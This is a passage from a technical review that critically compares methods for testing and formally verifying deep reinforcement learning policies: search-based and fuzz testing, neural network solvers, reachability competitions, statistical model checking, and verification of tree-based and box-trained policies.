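Replay would settle most of these doubts, as it would for Storm's counterexamples. Crashes in runs started from the altered state would confirm the critic's prediction, but an engineer would still have to show that the policy can reach that state. Le and colleagues don't report replaying the policy or checking that it can reach the state.

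*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows how many candidates such a check can remove. It presents STARLA, a genetic algorithm that creates new runs by joining the beginning of one run to the end of another at states where the agent's action values are similar. This kind of joining produced impossible paths in the policy graphs, so STARLA executes its final candidates and discards those that the agent doesn't follow. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the search proposed 5,313 runs on average as likely faults. Testing found 2,367 real faults, so at most 45% of the candidates were real. If the same rate applied to the 94 violations that Le and colleagues flagged in Maze, about 42 would be real.

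Some of STARLA's confirmed faults may occur only when the agent's sensors are slightly wrong. When the agent departed from the planned action, the test replaced the state the agent observed with the planned state, which was usually similar.

A crash can also be real but unavoidable. A car that starts one metre from a wall at full speed will hit it under any policy. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. This excludes unavoidable crashes, but it also misses faults that both policies share.

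### A hundred episodes in three environments

Le and colleagues gave each search 100 episodes to find violations by agents they describe as well trained. They compared their method with a search guided only by unfamiliarity and with DRLFuzz, which Wan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*. Wan and colleagues were concerned with agents that perform well on average but fail in settings underrepresented in their training. Le and colleagues describe DRLFuzz as following estimated risk regardless of what the recordings cover.

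| | Maze | Navigation2 | Dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, Le and colleagues | 94 | 86 | fewer than 100 |
| Violations, DRLFuzz | fewer than 94 | fewer than 86 | 100 |
| Diversity, Le and colleagues | 0.15 | 5.23 | 71.54 |
| Diversity, DRLFuzz | 0.30 | 11.36 | 34.96 |

Diversity is the average distance between the violating runs a method finds. Le and colleagues' search found more diverse violations than DRLFuzz in the dosing task, where the search guided only by unfamiliarity scored 27.82. In both navigation tasks, DRLFuzz's violations were about twice as far apart as those from Le and colleagues' search. Le and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps in simple environments.

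Each episode in Le and colleagues' search ends at its first flag, so 100 episodes can produce at most 100 violations. If they counted DRLFuzz's violations in the same way, its count of 100 is the maximum. The search starts from the riskiest recorded states and then alters them, so a count of 94 doesn't mean that the policy fails 94% of the time.

For the same reason, the time to the first violation adds little information. Le and colleagues' search needed one episode in every environment, as expected, since it flags about nine episodes in ten. DRLFuzz needed one or two episodes and was the fastest overall, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation2 and 22 seconds in Dosing. The search guided by unfamiliarity took six episodes in Maze and up to 398 seconds in the other environments.

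Le and colleagues emphasized novelty most. They measured how far the violations lay from the recorded data with the Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the spread of the data. For a single variable, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In the dosing task, DRLFuzz's violations had an average distance of 5.8. The average for Le and colleagues' violations was above 49, and it was 534 when the search could alter a state up to 20 times.

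They interpret the large distances as failures in unexplored, higher-risk regions. But impossible states also lie far from the data, and the measure can't distinguish them from possible states that are unexplored. A distance of 534 seems more likely to indicate impossible states than rare patients. DRLFuzz's violations are closer to situations the policy has already encountered, so a doctor might well want to see those first.

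Le and colleagues also argue that more alterations help in the dosing task because low glucose develops over many time steps. However, the printed algorithm limits the alterations within a single time step, so raising the limit moves the state further from the data without extending the search further into the future.

### A shield that uses the same critic

With a shield, the search still flagged 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, about a third fewer than without one. Le and colleagues conclude that the shield works and that the search is still needed, because Storm alone would have passed the policy.

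It is hard to tell how much safer the shielded policy is, because the same critic activates the shield and raises the flags. When the critic's risk estimate for a dangerous situation is too low, the shield stays off and no flag is raised. The critic can also overestimate the risk of a shielded policy, because it estimates the risk of following the original policy from the next step onward. Some of the 63 flags may therefore describe crashes that the shield would have prevented a moment later. Counting collisions in the simulator, with and without the shield, would avoid both problems.

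Le and colleagues first train an adversary that seeks out high safety costs. They then train the safety policy, which takes over when the shield acts, to differ from the adversary as much as possible. But a policy can differ from a dangerous one and still be dangerous. For example, if the adversary steers into the left wall of a corridor, a policy that steers into the right wall is about as different as possible, but it also crashes.

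They did not test a shield in the dosing task, where it may be too late to correct earlier doses by the time the next one looks risky.

### The theorem about missed violations

Le and colleagues state a theorem that, under three assumptions, the probability that the policy has an unsafe run and that both Storm and the search miss it is at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, an unsuccessful search would then be strong evidence of safety.

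One assumption is that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk. Limited data can't ensure this. If the recordings lack the dangerous transition, a critic trained on them may not mark the run's starting node as high-risk.

Storm may not report a violation even when the graph contains an unsafe run. Suppose the property requires safe arrival with probability at least 0.95, and in the graph a crash has probability 0.03 and safe arrival has probability 0.97. Storm correctly reports that the property holds. The crash is still an unsafe run under the theorem, and the proof wrongly assumes that Storm will detect it, because a single unsafe run does not by itself violate a probabilistic bound.

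The theorem also assumes that the critic's error is at most $\epsilon_r$ for every state and action. Testing this would require the true risk everywhere, including in unrecorded states. Even a perfect critic could miss violations. The cart in the corridor crashes in a fifth of its runs, but its risk before each crash is only 0.2, or less with discounting, so a search with a flag threshold of 0.5 would never flag it. The proof concludes that the critic will identify at least one risky step on any unsafe run, but this doesn't follow when crashes happen by chance.

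The remaining assumption is that the encoders recognise unfamiliar states and actions except with probability $\delta$. (The algorithm also uses $\delta$ for the unfamiliarity threshold, which is a different quantity.) The proof relies on this assumption for its claim that the search will include any unfamiliar region where an unsafe run begins. But the encoders can only assess states that the search has reached. Suppose every crash happens in an unrecorded side passage that the policy enters once in 1,000 episodes. Even with perfect encoders, 100 episodes will miss the passage with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, unless an alteration happens to place the search there.

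A valid bound would have to include the number of episodes and the chance that each one reaches the dangerous region. The theorem contains neither, so an engineer can't use it to decide how long to search.

### Guided searches against random testing

Le and colleagues don't report how many violations random simulation would have found, and guided searches don't always beat it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose agents that failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They then counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 attempts:

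| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzz testers, programs that repeatedly alter test inputs and keep the promising ones. Quality diversity is a search for failures that differ from one another. All three use the agent's reward as a guide, and in Cart Pole they needed three to five times as many tests as random testing. Every successful run there earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In Mountain Car, a slow success earns less than a fast one, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, although that number apparently excludes 2,000 passing tests used to prepare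 the fuzzer.

Reward can even lead the search away from failures. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, gives the example of an agent that ignores a stop sign, arrives sooner and earns more reward. A risk critic avoids this problem because it learns from safety costs, which is a good reason to guide the search with one, as Le and colleagues do, rather than with reward. But the critic needs recorded failures to learn from, and a good agent produces few.

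Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, uses neither a reward nor a critic. A person specifies which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. The method tries those first and then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones. With this human knowledge, it did best in three of the four tasks. It would be less useful where nobody knows what makes a start difficult, or where an agent can handle hard starts but fails from easier ones.

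Kang and colleagues gave five fuzz testers and random testing 12 hours each. In Mountain Car, random testing found 5,731 crashes, second to MDPFuzz's 5,861. It also came second on a simulated two-legged walker, with 8,026 crashes to the top method's 11,945. Random testing is fast because no time is spent guiding the search. It completed 445,000 tests of the walker, while one of the more elaborate methods completed only about 7,400 and found 97 crashes.

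Guidance helped more in the driving simulator CARLA, where 66 numbers define each test and only about 2,400 tests fit into the 12 hours. Random testing found 157 crashes and MDPFuzz found 291, although MDPFuzz's results varied widely between repetitions. MDPFuzz's crashes were also less varied, falling into two groups by behaviour, compared with about six for random testing.

The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so if one search finds nothing, another may still succeed. An engineer with a fixed budget might do better to divide it among several methods.

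The evidence for using unfamiliarity to guide the search is less encouraging. MDPFuzz originally favoured tests whose outcomes looked new. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, removed this preference and found that the simpler program usually did better. This doesn't refute Le and colleagues' approach, because they measure unfamiliarity differently. But they did not test their search without the encoders, and DRLFuzz differs from it in other ways too, so none of these comparisons shows how much the encoders contribute.

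### Testing where a decision matters

A tester can also look for situations in which one wrong action is fatal. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for the video game Super Mario Bros. A program first plays the game by trial and error and backtracks whenever Mario dies. The points just before these dead ends are boundary states, where survival is still possible but some action makes death certain. To test an agent, the program replays its own moves up to a boundary state and then gives the agent control for 40 steps.

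The least safe agent, which had the most actions to choose from, failed about 38% of these tests. The safest, which could only run and jump to the right, failed about 10%. Tests that began slightly before or after a boundary state revealed failures that the basic tests missed.

The program reaches each state by playing the game, so every test situation can occur in the game, unlike some of Le and colleagues' altered states. But because the program chooses the moves that lead there, an agent can fail a test in a situation it might never reach by itself. For example, an agent that always jumps early might never stand at the edge of the pit where it fails the test.

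If an MDP of the environment is available, importance can be exact. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by how much the choice of action can affect safety:

$$rank(s,n) = \max_{a,a'}\bigl(e_{opt}(s,a,n) - e_{opt}(s,a',n)\bigr).$$

Here $e_{opt}(s,a,n)$ is the highest probability of staying safe for $n$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Before testing begins, it equals one minus the minimum risk in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a car near an obstacle can stay safe with probability 1 by braking but at most 0.2 after accelerating, the importance of this state is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. On an empty road, the car can stay safe with probability 1 after any action, so the importance is 0 and there is no need to check which action the policy chooses.

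The program queries the policy in the most important states and removes from the model the actions that the policy doesn't choose. If the car accelerates near the obstacle, the best achievable probability there drops to 0.2. The states that lead there then become more important, and the program tests them next.

After each round, a model checker computes two estimates for every state. The optimistic estimate assumes the safest action wherever the policy is untested, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous. The policy is safe from a state if the pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, whatever it does in the untested states, and unsafe if even the optimistic estimate falls short. An unfinished search therefore still proves the policy safe or unsafe from some states, which neither random testing nor Le and colleagues' search can do.

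In a grid world with 196 states, where slippery tiles surround a pool of lava, the program needed 33 queries to classify every state. The policy was safe when starting from 145 of the states and unsafe from the other 51. When the program chose states at random instead, it had to query nearly all of them.

Pranger and colleagues also tested drone controllers on a model with 25,517 states. Each controller had to avoid buildings and stay within bounds with a probability of at least 0.95. The controllers' designers had built them to be safe, but in the two windiest settings the method found 15 and 775 states from which a controller was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible. At a lower wind level, ranking the states cut the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

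Querying the controller took only 0.02 seconds of those 4.5 minutes, and most of the rest was overhead and repeated model checking. With a policy this fast, it would probably be quicker to query every state and check the model once. The ranking should save more time with slow policies, such as the language model that took over four hours to query for 17 states of Frozen Lake.

For a skiing game with 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. They labeled a whole group unsafe if any test failed, and safe otherwise. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but no longer guaranteed that every state in a group labeled safe was safe. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random will miss it 80% of the time.

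### Falsifiers that learn

Reinforcement learning can also train the attacker. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trains a car to cause accidents among the vehicles behind it without having one itself. The car receives laser distance readings and controls its own steering and acceleration. The vehicles under attack follow fixed rules for cruise control and lane changes, so the experiment tests the attacker but not a learned driving policy.

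Chang and colleagues compared the attacker with the cross-entropy method, which samples manoeuvres from a template and gradually favours those that work. In 1,000 samples on a road with several lanes, the learned attacker found about 155 counterexamples and the cross-entropy method found 118. With a single line of cars, the cross-entropy method found 528 and the attacker found 104. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method's template suits that narrow scenario.

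On the multi-lane road, each simulation took 7.2 seconds with the learned attacker and 2.2 seconds with the cross-entropy method. At those speeds, the learned attacker found about 77 counterexamples per hour and the cross-entropy method about 190, even though the attacker found more per simulation. Chang and colleagues measured the attacker's accidents as more severe, which may justify the extra time. They did not test whether a better driver could have avoided the accidents, which Kang and colleagues' check with a second policy would help to determine.

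Engineers can also train a policy on the failures that a search finds. Retraining on the crashes from most of Kang and colleagues' test methods made the agent more robust, and the methods with more varied crashes brought the largest gains. *VESPA* (2026) starts some training episodes in verified counterexamples, which are regions that the current policy can reach and from which a violation is inevitable. Ordinary training might never sample these regions. Because retraining produces a new policy, engineers have to repeat their tests and proofs before they rely on it.

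## What limits the size of policies that can be verified

An engineer can repeat a proof after every round of retraining only if the proof is quick. The time it takes depends on the number of states in the environment, the size of the policy's network, the number of inputs to that network, and the length of the run. COOL-MC, which builds a Markov chain by querying the policy, can handle a large network but not a large environment. Solvers that analyse the network's weights are limited more by the size of the network than by the size of the environment.

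### Three objects, a million states

Suppose three objects move on a 10 × 10 grid. Each can be in any of 100 squares, so the environment has $100^3$, or a million, states. A fourth object raises this to 100 million and a fifth to 10 billion. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Dividing continuous quantities into levels has the same effect. A drone whose position, speed and orientation take 12 numbers has $10^{12}$ states even if each number is divided into only ten levels.

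The chain for COOL-MC's collision task on a 10 × 10 grid had exactly a million states and took 3,106 seconds to build, about three milliseconds per state. At that speed, building the drone's $10^{12}$ states would take almost a century. A larger network would make each query slower without adding states to the environment.

### Why exact verification is hard

Solvers that analyse weights search a given region for an input that leads to a forbidden action. They don't list states, so the region can contain infinitely many inputs. If every neuron only passed on a weighted sum, this search would be a linear programming problem, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, and computers solve those quickly. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Fixing each neuron in one of these two modes makes the network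 linear again, but a network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but there is a strong reason to doubt that any method is fast on every network. Networks can encode 3-SAT, a famous problem about choosing true or false for each of a set of variables. The choice must satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C". To encode this clause, let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false, and add the neuron

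$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\bigr).$$

It outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs another term for each variable, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes every clause output and every variable term zero if and only if the clauses have a solution. Verification is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a solver that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and through 3-SAT every problem in the class NP.

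*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof that reachability is NP-complete, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), networks used in practice easily meet the conditions that make the problem NP-hard.

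NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four solvers gave correct answers for all 100 networks encoding 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

The number of inputs also limits which policies can be verified. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of roughly $n^{kd}$ pieces for $k$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs. With one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the bound is about 4,000 pieces for two inputs and 69 billion for six. An algorithm can check the pieces one by one, so wide networks are manageable if they have few layers and few inputs.

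Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, every algorithm needs an exponent that grows with the number of inputs.

### Bounding the output and splitting the input

Many solvers start with bound propagation, a quick method that overestimates the range of a network's outputs. It takes a region of inputs, given as a lower and an upper limit for each input, and computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. The true output always lies within the final limits. The result is then one of three, as in Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC. If the final limits lie entirely outside the unsafe set, the region is proved safe. If they lie entirely inside it, every input in the region is a violation. If they overlap it only partly, the question is undecided.

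Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as a case where the limits lie entirely inside the unsafe set. This is stricter than necessary, since one failing input is enough to establish a violation. An undecided region can therefore contain a real violation, and solvers also search such regions for a failing input.

A small example shows where the extra width comes from. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad\text{for } 0 \le x \le 1.$$

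The result is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1. It then treats the two as independent, as if one could be 1 while the other is 0, and so bounds $f$ between −1 and 1.

Suppose an output of 0.1 or more is unsafe. The limits overlap the unsafe set, so the solver halves the range of $x$ and tries again. On a piece of width $w$, the limits are $-w$ and $w$. Eight pieces give an upper limit of 0.125, which is still too high, and 16 give 0.0625, which proves the output is safe. The same grid over six inputs has $16^6$ boxes, or about 16.8 million. Solvers split only the undecided boxes, so many problems need far fewer, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

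Halving can also go on forever. The output never exceeds 0, but interval arithmetic can't prove this no matter how many pieces there are, because $w$ is always positive.

Better solvers bound each neuron's output with linear functions of the input. Consider $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is just $x$, so the solver gets $x - x = 0$ without splitting. When $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, the ReLU bends at zero, and the solver encloses it between two lines, for example $x/2$ below and $(x+1)/2$ above. The upper bound on $f$ is then $(x+1)/2 - x/2 = 0.5$, compared with 1 for interval arithmetic. Splitting the range at zero makes the ReLU linear on each side, so two pieces are enough to prove that $f$ is exactly 0. Splitting on whether each neuron is active or inactive always terminates, because the number of combinations is finite, though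 it may be enormous.

The solver α,β-CROWN combines such lines with splitting and adjusts their slopes to tighten the limits. It won the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues note that the best solvers all use this general approach on graphics processors.

### Which solvers handle which policies

Marzari and colleagues sort solvers by the networks they accept, the horizon they cover and the strength of their verdict. A complete solver always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. These are some of their entries:

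| Solver or method | Networks | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | one decision | sound, and complete with enough splitting |
| Marabou | fully connected, convolutional | one decision | sound and complete |
| NeuralSAT | fully connected | one decision | sound and complete |
| nnenum, PyRAT | fully connected, convolutional | one decision | sound |
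| Neural Lyapunov methods | learned safety certificates | many steps | sound, in some cases complete |
| PL-MDP | fully connected, after abstraction | many steps | probabilistic |

Convolutional networks mostly process images. Only three methods in the survey's full table cover more than one decision. In the survey's tests on policies for tasks such as landing a spacecraft, bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

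Solvers can handle surprisingly large networks when checking a single decision. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed in the July 2026 competition. The time limit per case was 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, and 100 seconds for the vision transformers and the general image classifier.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
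| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| General image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifier | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The smallest image networks, the transformers, were the hardest because their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Some VGGNet16 cases let only a few pixels vary, so the number of inputs that vary can be far below 150,000.

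ACAS Xu shows how much solvers have improved. When researchers first verified its properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed at most 2.4 seconds for each of the first ten cases.

A solver can also contain bugs. Six of the 13 solvers gave at least two answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One early prototype gave 955 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, compared with 62% for α,β-CROWN, but most cases with known violations had been removed from that test, so a faulty solver that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. An engineer who needs a proof would be safer running two unrelated solvers.

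### Why bounds loosen over a run

Loose bounds cause the most error over a run of many steps, because each step starts from the previous step's bounds and the extra width accumulates, as it does in MOSAIC's growing boxes.

Suppose a controller keeps a cart near position 0. At position $x$ it moves the cart by $-0.5x$, so the distance from 0 halves at every step. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the movement as independent and adds their ranges, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the cart is within 0.001 of 0, but repeating this calculation gives −58 to 58.

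Ignoring how the movement depends on the position causes the same error as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Solvers reduce this error by tracking the dependence, but realistic motion is curved, and approximating it leaves some error at every step. A wider range of states can also include some where the network chooses a different action, and the solver then has to follow the consequences of both actions.

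Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition for controllers running together with a known model of their environment. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, far fewer than the largest networks in the table above. Three of the four programs gave these results, with times in seconds:

| Task | Hidden layers | State variables | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
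|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 | undecided | – | undecided |

The navigation and docking controllers are reinforcement learning policies. Simulations suggest that the docking controller is safe, but nobody has proved it. Sasaki and colleagues write that the set of possible states that CORA computes "explodes over time". They attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

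Splitting the starting region helps but adds computing time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 boxes, which is the main reason its proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a starting region 100 times narrower in each of six variables. On a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart for about 500 steps, CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four variables, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

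The two navigation controllers have the same number of neurons, yet CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other. The one verified faster was trained robustly, which means updating the network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. This probably makes the network react less sharply to small changes in its input, so the limits stay closer together. Robust training may be more useful than a faster solver for engineers who can still choose how to train a policy.

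Between 2025 and 2026, the verification programs got faster but solved essentially the same tasks. For example, JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Replacing a long run with one step

A safety certificate avoids the accumulation of errors. It identifies a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the cart cannot leave in one step under the policy. If the cart starts in the set, it is still there after one step, and by the same argument after any number of steps. In the example above, the positions from −1 to 1 form such a set, because from any of them the next position lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

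A solver then has to check only one step, but for every state in the region instead of a small starting set. Ladner and colleagues include 12 such checks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three solvers decided all of them, proving six certificates correct and finding violations in the other six.

Finding the certificate is the hard part. Engineers can derive one by hand for simple systems, but for other systems they usually train a second network to represent it. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, because the fault may lie only in the certificate. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

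### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking estimates a failure probability from simulated runs. It needs neither the network's weights nor a list of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from $n$ independent runs is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, $n$ is 18,445, whether the system is the cart or a city's traffic. The formula does not include the number of states or the size of the network, although both affect how long each run takes.

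The formula is much less favourable for rare failures, because reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. If the tester sees no failures, a direct calculation gives a stronger result, but confirming with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs still takes about three million runs without a failure. In the driving simulator CARLA, where about 2,400 tests fitted into 12 hours, three million would take around 20 months.

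Sampling also provides no guarantee about individual starting states. *VESPA*, a November 2026 paper on decision-tree policies, describes a pole-balancing policy that failed from only 12 of $10^8$ sampled starts. A test of 1,000 runs would find no failures 99.99% of the time, and it would take about 25 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The policy would meet a limit of one failure per million runs but not a requirement that no start may lead to failure.

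Sampling can also speed up the search for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On an aircraft task in Marzari and colleagues' comparison, an exact method found the whole unsafe region in 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses bounds, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. The missing 9% would matter a great deal in a proof of safety, but probably not in deciding where to retrain.

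### Policies in the form of trees

If a decision tree tests one variable at a time, each leaf corresponds to a box of states that all receive the same action. A verifier can split a box of possible states along the leaf boundaries without approximating the policy, but it still has to approximate the environment's dynamics.

*VESPA* combines such a verifier with retraining:

1. Start with the box of permitted starting states and compute the states the policy can reach, step by step.
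2. If a box leaves the safe region, trace it back several steps to the states it came from.
3. Retrain the tree, starting half of the training episodes in those earlier states and the rest in ordinary ones.
4. Verify the new tree, keep it if it does at least as well, and repeat.

The method starts from earlier states because a policy can learn nothing useful once the pole has fallen. For the pole task, it goes back ten steps.

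In the pole task, the verifier could prove the original trees safe for 63.8 steps on average. Retraining with counterexamples raised this to at least 92.7. Retraining without them, as a control, reached 85.2 and needed ten rounds to get as far as the full method did in two. Earlier work on tree policies had proved safety for only ten steps in this task. But no tree reached the goal of 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

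In the other task, a car has to get out of a valley within 200 steps. The method produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 without counterexamples. The verifier cut the car's starting positions into 16,384 pieces, which was feasible because only the position varies at the start. In the pole task, four quantities vary at the start, so cutting each as finely would give about $7 \times 10^{16}$ boxes.

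Small errors also grow during these proofs. In the pole task, a typical box was at most 0.02% too wide after one step, which alone would add only about 4% over 200 steps. A slightly oversized box causes a greater problem because it can cross into a neighbouring leaf, where the tree chooses another action. The verifier then has to follow an extra box that may contain no reachable state, so an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong, as with other over-approximations.

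A tree verifier can't check an existing neural network, only a tree that imitates it, and imitating the network doesn't ensure that the tree is safe. Of 21 trees that imitated a trained network on the pole task, 20 failed from at least one of $10^8$ sampled starting states.

### Training on abstract states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) keeps the neural network but restricts its input. It divides the state space into boxes before training and gives the network only the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state. The network must therefore choose the same action everywhere in that box, so no node contains states with different actions, as can happen when a finished policy is abstracted.

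To verify the policy, the program queries the network once per box and computes which states the chosen action can lead to. Suppose a car's position is between 0 and 0.2, its speed is between 0 and 0.02, and the network accelerates slightly to the right. The task's equations then put the next position between 0 and 0.22 and the next speed between −0.0015 and 0.0189. The program adds an edge from the current box to every box that overlaps these ranges, and gives the resulting graph to a model checker. If the property fails, the program splits the boxes where the failure occurred and resumes training with the smaller boxes.

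The size of the network then has almost no effect on the check. The table compares Jin and colleagues' verification times with those of Verisig 2.0, a program that analyses ordinary networks of the same size:

| Task | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| Car in a valley | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| Cart on a spring | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
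| Cart on a spring | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property, while Verisig verified 8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Verisig, which doesn't support most of the properties it failed to verify. Verisig was faster on one simple task, taking 4.6 seconds to Trainify's 89.

The guarantee holds only if the computed ranges contain every possible next state. Jin and colleagues find the limits of these ranges with a general numerical optimiser, which can miss the true maximum or minimum of a nonlinear function. In their paper, the car example gives an upper speed limit of 0.0165, although the car can reach 0.0189. This may only be a mistake in the text, but a program with the same error could miss a violation.

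When a policy is trained on boxes, the difficulty of verifying it comes from the environment rather than the network. Halving a box in every variable produces 16 smaller boxes for four variables and 4,096 for twelve. Jin and colleagues limit the number of boxes by splitting only the variables that appear in the property, but this may leave the policy too coarse in the others. The method also assumes a known environment without randomness. It has to be chosen before training begins, so an engineer who receives a finished network would have to train a new policy to use it.
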